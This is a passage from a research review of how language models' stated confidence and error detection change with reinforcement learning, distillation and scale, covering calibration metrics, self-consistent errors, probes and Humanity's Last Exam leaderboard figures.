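| Without the reflection on confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No working | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

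Removing the alternatives and backtracking eliminated nearly all of the improvement in ECE, but only part of the improvement in AUROC. So even a one-sided argument for an answer helped the model rank its answers, while good calibration seems to depend on having considered other answers. The edit may exaggerate this dependence, because deleting everything that counted against the final answer made each case look stronger than it had been. Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but raised AUROC. On TriviaQA, its confidence was then nearly always 95% or 65%, and those two values separated right answers from wrong ones better than the original spread did.

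Prompting alone can produce the benefit. With three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt, ordinary GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Forcing reasoning models to think longer by adding "Wait," to the end of their reasoning brought no reliable further gain.

This helps reconcile the two sets of results. Yoon's team compared finished models, which differ in more than reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen was trained by distillation. Their study therefore shows how exploratory reasoning affects confidence, whatever training produced it. The HotpotQA model trained by Damani and colleagues averaged only 92 tokens per question, which leaves little room to explore alternatives. Right-or-wrong rewards may improve stated confidence when they lead to long, exploratory reasoning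 and make it more uniform when they don't, though neither study tests this directly.

### Scoring confidence as well as correctness

The most direct remedy is to make the model state a confidence during training and grade that too. Damani and colleagues define the reward for an answer with mark $z$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and stated confidence $q$ as

$$R=z-(q-z)^2 ,$$

which is correctness minus the squared confidence error. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

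$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so honest reporting is best for any given answer. The remaining term, $p^2$, is largest for the answer most likely to be right.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 60% confidence earns 0.84 when the answer is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Stating 100% earns 1 or −1, for an average of 0.20, and stating 30% averages 0.27. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance of being right and stating 40% averages 0.16.

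The reward needs the correctness term because without it, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with log loss would bring that problem back, because log loss has no upper limit. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would then average 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, below the zero for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

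Damani's team trained the same base model with this reward. They compared it with an alternative that took more compute, training a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether answers from the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning were right.

| Training task and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE of separate checker | AUROC of separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
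| HotpotQA, six other tests | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Maths, three maths tests | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Maths, five other tests | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Accuracy was either higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning or within about 2 points of it. ECE fell on all the tests, though it remained above 0.20 on unrelated ones. The improvement came mainly from the new reward and much less from asking the model to reflect. The same reflection prompt lowered the ordinary reinforcement-trained model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 without reflection.

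Discrimination also improved, but less than the fall in ECE suggests. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 with ordinary training to 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would score 0.235, so removing the overconfidence accounts for most of the drop. The AUROC of 0.69 is also no better than the 0.72 from the ordinary model's token probabilities, so on this task the reward may have taught the model to express information it already had. On maths, the separate checker reached an AUROC of 0.78, so the answers and working contained clues to correctness that the model's stated confidence missed.

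van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, rewarded a model's own confidence without checking any answers. By the theory of sharpening, this should simply push confidence up. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it cut the ECE of Google's Gemma 2 from 0.161 to 0.051 with PPO, at an unchanged accuracy of 97%. With only 3% of answers wrong, an ECE of 0.161 means that the model was mostly underconfident, so higher confidence was what it needed. On grade-school maths, ECE barely changed.

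### Distillation from a teacher that has seen the answer

In on-policy distillation, a newer way to pass on ability, the student writes an answer, a teacher computes its own probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies versions in which the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains help such as a correct solution or feedback from a checker.

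If the answer ends with a stated confidence, the student learns to copy that too. Suppose the student gets a question right in three attempts out of ten, while the teacher gets it right every time because its prompt contains the solution. A confidence of 100% is correct for the teacher but 70 percentage points too high for the student. Zhang's team prove that the student can't in general recover the teacher's confidence from the question alone, and that choosing helpful hints makes the copied confidence too high on average.

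They tested two distillation methods on two models and two tasks, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Average stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed each time. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, one method raised confidence from 89.7% to 93.5% and accuracy from 31% to 81%, which cut the gap from 59 points to 13. They still conclude that distillation worsens overconfidence.

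Their remedy changes the confidence the student is trained on, but not the reasoning. The student answers each question eight times, a program marks the answers, and the fraction correct replaces the confidence at the end of the student's answer and in the teacher's prompt. With the stronger distillation method, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.298 to 0.133 on tool use, but only from 0.157 to 0.141 on chemistry.

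Zhang and colleagues also set the chemistry result beside those of twelve released models.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B with the remedy | 80.6% | 0.770 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 0.874 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 | 0.278 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 0.929 | 0.214 |
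| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.9% | 0.989 | 0.360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 0.984 | 0.365 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.0% | 0.979 | 0.379 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.7% | 1.000 | 0.433 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.6% | 0.974 | 0.498 |

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on chemistry questions from the same collection, while the others saw the task for the first time, so its accuracy shows little about general ability. (The paper elsewhere gives its accuracy as 80.3%, and 80.6% for the same method without the remedy.) The model's mean confidence is within 4 points of its accuracy, which makes it look better calibrated than it is. The ECE of 0.141 means that larger errors in both directions partly cancelled out. Claude Opus 4.6 and both GPT models were better calibrated without training on the task.

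### Is capability to blame?

Zhang's team call the released models' overconfidence a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", but their table doesn't support a law. The most accurate model had the lowest ECE. Models that are equally capable on a task can also be calibrated very differently. Four models had accuracies between 71.4% and 72.9%, but their ECEs ranged from 0.080 to 0.278. The released models' accuracies are all multiples of 1/210, which suggests the test had 210 questions. Results from a test that small are fairly noisy, but probably not noisy enough to explain such a large gap.

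Training experiments that hold model size fixed also suggest that capability itself does not damage calibration. If it did, restoring calibration would require giving up accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning in *Know When You're Wrong* produced both the best ECE and the highest average accuracy. In the eight comparisons that Zhang's team ran, replacing the confidence target never lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

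The confidence-scoring reward is more disputed. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower than with right-or-wrong rewards in all four comparisons. With Qwen3-8B on chemistry, for example, it was 65.8% rather than 74.5%. The best policy under this reward still gives the most likely answer, so the loss must come from how training went in practice. Zhang's team were testing a competing method and started from instruction-tuned models, whereas Damani's team started from a base model. The drop in accuracy may depend on such choices.

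Greater capability therefore doesn't have to bring poor calibration, and the training objective explains it better. "Erosion" doesn't quite describe the change in stated confidence, though. The base model that Damani's team used already averaged about 93% confidence before any reinforcement learning, so right-or-wrong rewards could raise it by at most about 7 points. Training with a reward that doesn't depend on stated confidence mostly leaves existing overconfidence in place.

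The one experiment here that varied model size systematically had a similar result. Zhang and colleagues distilled Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With ordinary distillation, average confidence stayed near 100% at every size. With the remedy, average confidence rose along with accuracy. The smallest model was right about 58% of the time, with an average confidence of about 30%. The paper describes this as faithful, though the confidence is 28 points too low. Yoon and colleagues also found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models over ordinary ones grew with size.

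Discrimination is harder to restore than calibration. Zhang's team measured discrimination by how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. On tool use, the remedy raised this score for Qwen3-8B from 0.085 to 0.555 with the weaker distillation method. Much of that gain could come from breaking ties, since random confidences with no ties would score 0.5. When they trained the model on tool use and tested it on chemistry, the remedy still improved calibration, cutting ECE from 0.599 to 0.358, but the discrimination score barely changed, going from 0.353 to 0.348.

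The remedy also can't teach the model to tell right answers from wrong answers to the same question, because its target, the success rate on that question, is the same for both.

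## Which errors survive as post-trained models grow

ECE and AUROC each summarise all of a model's wrong answers in one number, which can hide a change in the kind of mistake that remains. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sorted the errors of nine instruction-tuned models by whether the model repeats them. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models.

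### Counting repeated errors

For each question, Tan and colleagues generated the model's greedy answer by choosing the most probable token at every step. If that answer was wrong, they drew 15 random samples at a temperature of 0.5. (A temperature below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely.) They called the error self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. They counted two answers as having the same meaning if a separate language-inference model classified each as implying the other.

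The models were Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion. On both SciQ and TriviaQA, inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The Qwen series is the cleaner comparison, because the two smaller Llama models come from a later release than the two larger ones.

Tan and colleagues' counts do not track individual questions across model sizes. If a small and a large model each make 100 self-consistent errors, the large model may be making the same 100 errors. It may also have corrected all of them and now give consistent wrong answers to 100 other questions, on which the small model's answers varied. Errors survive only in the first case, but the totals fit both.

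### How well each signal detects them

To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, one with only inconsistent errors and one with only self-consistent errors, and matched the numbers of right and wrong answers. They tested token probability, P(True), the entropy of sampled answers grouped by meaning, and a probe, which is a small classifier trained here on labelled right and wrong answers. The probe's input is the model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text.

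Each cell below gives the AUROC on SciQ, first for inconsistent errors and then for self-consistent ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Mistral, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.46 | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.74, 0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.76, 0.62 | 0.67, 0.53 | 0.76, 0.66 |
| Entropy of samples | 0.88, 0.46 | 0.82, 0.48 | 0.88, 0.54 | 0.82, 0.36 |
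| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91, 0.73 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.90, 0.74 | 0.86, 0.78 |
| Same, plus a second model | 0.94, 0.83 | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.93, 0.79 | 0.93, 0.85 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.75 | 0.87, 0.77 |
| Same, plus a second model | 0.94, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.81 | 0.93, 0.85 |

Entropy fails to detect self-consistent errors almost by definition. The samples agree completely on these errors, so a signal based only on agreement cannot rank any correct answer above them. Its AUROC therefore cannot exceed 0.5, apart from noise between sets of samples.

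The drops in the other rows are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. P(True) holds up better on TriviaQA, where its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.68 and 0.75. So a model that repeats the same wrong answer 15 times may still give that answer a lower P(True) than most of its correct answers.

Tan and colleagues show that self-consistent errors persist as models grow and that mid-sized models detect them poorly. They did not test detection across the whole size series, so their data leave open whether larger models detect these errors any better.

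### Reading a second model's internal states

The "second model" rows come from Tan and colleagues' cross-model probe. They gave the question and the first model's answer to another model, trained a second probe on that model's hidden states, and took a weighted average of the two probes' scores, choosing the weight on separate data. Adding the second model improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons across the two datasets. The method needs only one pass through the second model and no extra samples.

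For answers from Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the probe on the model's own states had an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B did about as well, at 0.813, and combining the two gave 0.845. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weight for the Qwen2.5-7B probe was zero. The gain therefore seems to come partly from reading a different model and partly from reading a stronger one. Using a second model is a practical way to find errors, but it doesn't show that the first model knows when it is wrong.

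Tan and colleagues developed this method because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But the Llama model is five times larger and presumably answers many of those questions correctly, which lowers the overlap. The figure does not measure how often two models agree when both are wrong.

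### A stable count and a growing share

Tan and colleagues show their counts only in charts, so the numbers below are invented to follow the same pattern. Three models of increasing size answer 1,000 questions. Inconsistent errors fall from 300 to 50, while self-consistent errors stay at 100. The last three columns use the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ and assume that how well each signal detects each kind of error does not change with model size.

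| Accuracy | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent share | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of P(True) | AUROC of two-model probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 100 | 25% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 150 | 100 | 40% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 85% | 50 | 100 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

An AUROC over a mixture of errors is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by their shares. Overall discrimination can therefore worsen as models grow if harder-to-detect errors make up a larger share of the total, even if the models get no worse at detecting either kind. The decline is steepest for sample agreement and slight for the two-model probe.

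A user of the largest model is still better off, because the chance of any error has fallen from 40% to 15% while the chance of a self-consistent error has stayed at 10%. Unanimous answers may also have become more reliable. If the smallest model gives 300 unanimous right answers and the largest gives 700, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong falls from 100 in 400 to 100 in 800. Agreement can therefore become stronger evidence that an answer is right even as checking for disagreement catches a smaller share of errors.

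The assumption that error detection stays fixed as models grow may also be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved with size in base models, and a similar improvement in post-trained models could offset the change in the mix of errors.

### Stated confidence stays near the top of the scale

Stated confidence changes even less with size. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The Qwen2.5 series covers the widest range of sizes. Median stated confidence was 80% to 100% at every size.

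| Qwen2.5 size | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 67% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 43% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 75% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 88% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 92% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 79% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

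ECE falls largely because of the always-90% effect, and Google's Gemma 3 models are an even clearer example. Assuming they were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on ARC was about 94% for the 1-billion-parameter model, which got 26% of the questions right, and about 96% for the 12-billion-parameter model, which got 89% right. The larger model's AUROC was 0.51, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its remaining errors.

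Among the Qwen models, AUROC rose with size on both tests. The 14-billion-parameter model made only about 100 errors on ARC, so its AUROC of 0.66 is uncertain by about 0.03, but the increase from the smallest model is too large to be noise. Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no such rise, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.54. Among small models, stated confidence therefore discriminates somewhat better as size increases in one family, but the gain is much smaller than the improvement in ECE implies.

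Rewording the prompt for three of the models left median confidence between 0.90 and 0.95. All the models ran in compressed form, which may have affected their answers.

### Is the missing signal inside the model?

A model's internal states might separate right answers from wrong ones even when its stated confidence does not. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an early step with a wrong one and let the model continue. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden states, distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model. The models almost never hedged, however. When a prompt asked for a confidence score, the scores clustered at two extreme values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

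However, the same probe could not predict which alterations would change the model's answer from right to wrong (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). Goel and colleagues describe the pattern as "knowing but not saying", but detecting an error in the context is different from detecting that the final answer is wrong. The researchers trained the probe only to recognise altered problems. Every problem in the second test was altered, so there was little reason to expect the probe's scores to track the outcome. A probe trained on outcomes might have done better.

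When the models redid the altered step, the share of problems on which the probe raised an alarm fell from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, with no corresponding gain in accuracy. The models got fewer than a third of even the unaltered problems right, so most failures had some other cause. The paper also acknowledges that a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

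Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence of an unexpressed signal, because they trained a probe to predict correctness. When trained on one dataset and tested on self-consistent errors from the other, the probe beat P(True) in seven of eight comparisons. Some of that advantage came from training, since the probe had labelled examples and P(True) did not. Still, the models' hidden states seem to contain more information about these errors than their answers to "is this true?" do.

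Models also make some errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model got right in its greedy answer and in five random samples. They then asked the same questions after an introduction in which either a child asks for help with a school project or a student takes a hard test where guessing is better than leaving a blank. For each model, they found the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above this threshold, depending on the model and the certainty measure.

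Wrong answers from Google's Gemma 2 27B had certainty levels similar to those from the 9B version, and in some cases slightly higher. Instruction tuning made a clearer difference. About a fifth of wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the base Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

These percentages do not estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose introductions that produced mistakes. The test introduction says that most students get at most three of four questions right, so a model continuing the story realistically should sometimes write a wrong answer for Bob. Its certainty may then be about how the story continues more than about what is true. This explanation does not fit the child's request, which produced the same pattern. For Llama on TriviaQA, the two introductions produced many of the same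 high-certainty errors, with an overlap of 27% compared with under 4% for randomly chosen errors.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the models had the knowledge by adjusting their hidden states during generation. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions they could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of the errors on questions they consistently got wrong. Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge were high-certainty. Adding facts to a model will not necessarily remove such errors, since the model already has the relevant facts.

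### Temperature, answer keys and easy questions

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 makes errors look more consistent than they would at the model's ordinary probabilities. Suppose a single token decides between a wrong answer with 80% probability and a right one with 20%. At a temperature of 0.5, the split becomes about 94/6, and the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is 40%, compared with under 4% at a temperature of 1. If the original split is 90/10, the chances are 83% at a temperature of 0.5 and 21% at a temperature of 1.

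Some of Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors may therefore be answers about which the model was measurably uncertain. If larger models have sharper probabilities, more of their errors will also count as self-consistent, which could keep the number of such errors from falling as models grow. Token probability should detect some of this uncertainty, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.46 to 0.63. The measure averaged over every token in the reply, so uncertainty about wording may have obscured uncertainty about the answer. Repeating the comparison across model sizes at a temperature of 1 would show how much temperature affects the count.

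Wrong answer keys could produce the same trend. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that consistently gives the correct answer will be marked wrong every time, and larger models will do this more often. With 20 such questions in 1,000, they would make up 5% of the errors for a model that makes 400, and 13% for one that makes 150. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their grader's decisions with a human's and found one disagreement, but that tests how well the grader compares answers with the key, not whether the key is right.

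The low overlap between models is some evidence against this explanation. If the answer key were wrong and two models were both right, they would give the same "wrong" answer, yet Llama 3.1 70B repeated fewer than a tenth of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Questions with several defensible answers remain a possible cause, because each model could consistently give a different one.

The datasets may also be too easy. Large models answer most trivia and school science questions correctly, and their few remaining errors may be mostly fixed misconceptions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions of varying difficulty, which they grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. They divided each model's error into bias, which comes from consistent mistakes, and variance, from answers that change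 between samples.

The share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions, which agrees with Tan and colleagues, but stayed constant or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues describe this last trend as noisy. The share of repeated errors may therefore grow mainly on questions that models have nearly mastered.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, dispute this use of variance. They found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend on the same raw data, with larger models more consistent. One problem is that some versions of the variance-based measure calculate bias from the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, all the remaining error counts as variance, so a model that goes from mostly wrong to mostly right on a hard question can appear less consistent. But the conventional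 measures also rise when a model gets more questions right, so they cannot show what happens to the errors that remain.

### Evidence from newer models

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tests this more closely on newer models. Althoubi ran Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters with its reasoning mode on and off. Switching the mode changes a model's capability without changing its weights. He sampled eight answers to each problem at temperature 0.6 and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match.

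| Test | 8 billion, reasoning off | 32 billion, reasoning off | 8 billion, reasoning on | 32 billion, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The first three tests are competition-style maths, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. Turning reasoning on made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. It also did so in all nine comparisons that Althoubi could restrict to problems with at least two errors in each mode. The number of problems the models got mostly wrong fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. This matches the pattern of fewer but more repetitive errors that Tan and colleagues found, and here reasoning is the cause.

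The larger model's wrong answers were less alike in eight of the ten comparisons, and the large increase in similarity on AMC comes from a handful of problems. Agreement among samples also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better at 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, its AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.956 with reasoning off and from 0.918 to 0.939 with reasoning on. On the other four tests, it rose from 0.869 to 0.893 with reasoning off and from 0.805 to 0.830 with reasoning on.

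Two sizes from one family are not enough to overturn a nine-model series, and the probability that two errors match is a different measure from the number of unanimous errors. But the results do not support the idea that agreement generally becomes a less reliable sign of error as models grow. If the pattern holds elsewhere, how a model gains capability may matter more than its size.

Highly consistent errors also occur on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to GPQA Diamond and competition maths problems, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had agreement of about 80% or more in 77% of cases, and its answer was wrong in 48% of those. Part of this agreement came from the position of the options, since shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Althoubi points out that the runs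 came from students on a graduate course, who did not record the exact model versions.

A smaller, exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found the same kind of overconfidence. Ding also found that models from different developers shared confident errors more often than they would by chance. The 9.6% overlap between Qwen and Llama may therefore understate how often newer models share mistakes on hard questions.

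## Stated probabilities of released frontier models

Most evidence about the confidence of leading commercial models comes from benchmarks in which models give an answer and a probability that it is correct. Calibration error on the best-known benchmark has fallen substantially since early 2025, but higher accuracy alone could explain much of this.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced HLE, a test of difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. The test is now fixed at 2,500 questions. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short, exact answer. Each model gives a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the answer with the key. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, keeps a public table of results.

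HLE took this way of asking from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI found that its models were right less often than their stated confidence implied, and that GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller versions, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini. The larger models also got more questions right, which may explain some of that difference, since a model that always states 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 90%.

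HLE reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error instead of ECE. Both start by grouping answers by confidence, but the RMS version squares the gap in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root:

$$E=\sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If half the answers have a gap of 80 points and the other half have a gap of 20, ECE is 50 points and the RMS error is 58.

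Scale does not list mean confidence, but accuracy $a$ and the error $E$ limit what it can be. The RMS error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence $\bar c$ and accuracy, so $\bar c$ is at most $a+E$. If the model is overconfident in every group, there is also a lower limit, because squaring a gap between 0 and 1 cannot make it larger:

$$a+E^2\;\le\;\bar c\;\le\;a+E.$$

Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article reproduces Scale's figures from 18 February 2026 for one model from each of eight developers. The last two columns apply these limits.

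| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Lowest mean confidence, if overconfident throughout | Highest mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4% | 80 | 68% | 84% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77 | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 5.7% | 83 | 75% | 89% |
| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3% | 79 | 71% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4% | 67 | 69% | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 31.6% | 49 | 56% | 81% |
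| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.4% | 46 | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.9% | 50 | 71% | 96% |

Accuracy rises tenfold down the table, while the highest possible mean confidence stays between 80% and 96%. If a model stated 88% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be 84 points at Nova Pro's accuracy and 42 at Gemini's, close to the errors in the table. The figures are therefore consistent with accuracy rising while confidence barely changed, as happened among small open models.

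The limits are too wide to prove this. Claude Opus 4.6's average confidence could have been as low as 56% or as high as 80%, which is close to Nova Pro's. The lower figure would require an odd pattern, with some groups of answers all wrong at 100% confidence and the others perfectly calibrated, but intermediate values are quite plausible.

Picking one model per developer also hides some of the variation. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the latest version of Scale's table, gives calibration errors for 53 models.

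| Accuracy | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Mean of accuracy plus error | Range of accuracy plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 86.2 | 76–94 |
| 10–30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 78.9 | 54–94 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 85.7 | 67–97 |

On average, the limit on mean confidence is the same for the most accurate models as for the least accurate ones, but individual models differ a great deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, now at 46.4% accuracy, has a calibration error of 51, while another model with 46.5% accuracy has an error of 20. Gemini's mean confidence was at least 72% if it was overconfident throughout, whereas the other model's was at most 67%. Equally accurate models can therefore differ clearly in confidence, which is evidence against any fixed relation between capability and calibration.

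Models with similar accuracy already differed widely in calibration error on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in August 2025. One model had 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34, while another had 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72. The most accurate model at that time had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50. When the test launched, models typically had accuracy below 10% and errors above 80.

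The most accurate model in the latest table answers 54.8% of the questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39. A model with the same accuracy that stated 94% confidence on every question would have the same error. Between February and May 2026, OpenAI's entry in Wikipedia's selection changed from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, with accuracy rising from 31.6% to 44.3% and calibration error falling from 49 to 38. Anthropic's entry changed from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7, with accuracy rising by less than 2 points and calibration error by 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 46.1% accuracy, has no calibration figure yet.

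Scale reports no AUROC, so the series cannot show whether any of these models gives its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also objects to using calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because that error only scores probability estimates made after the model has answered. A model that answered all 2,500 questions wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, even though it had invented every answer.

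### How the choice of questions affects the error

HLE overstates how overconfident the early models tested on it were in general. Contributors' questions reached human review only if several frontier models had failed them, or done no better than chance on the multiple-choice ones. This filter can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a test keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the model's accuracy on that test is 0%, its confidence is still 80%, and its calibration error is 80 points.

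Suppose a newer model is also right 80% of the time at 80% confidence, but its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. It would get about 160 of the 200 questions right and have no calibration error. The error would have fallen from 80 to zero even though both models were perfectly calibrated before the filtering. Real models share many mistakes, and HLE's questions would be hard even without the filtering, so the actual effect must be smaller. But some of the improvement since early 2025 probably comes from testing models that weren't used to choose the questions.

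Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, which grows as accuracy rises. According to Wikipedia, FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 70%. If 15% of the keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong key, its measured accuracy falls to 51% and its apparent overconfidence rises from 10 points to 19.

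The Center for AI Safety continually corrects a separate version, HLE-Rolling, and released an update in September 2026. The Center maintains this version for when errors in the original questions limit the best models' scores. The update also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a difference in calibration error between HLE-Rolling and the original test could come from either the corrected answer keys or the change in difficulty.

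### ConfidenceBench and a human tester

Confidence Bench avoids the filter, because the first author wrote all 200 questions by hand and kept them private. ffrench-Constant and colleagues divided them equally among four types: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, recall of particular words in well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They tested each of 15 models on the full set three times and scored the stated probabilities with the Brier score.

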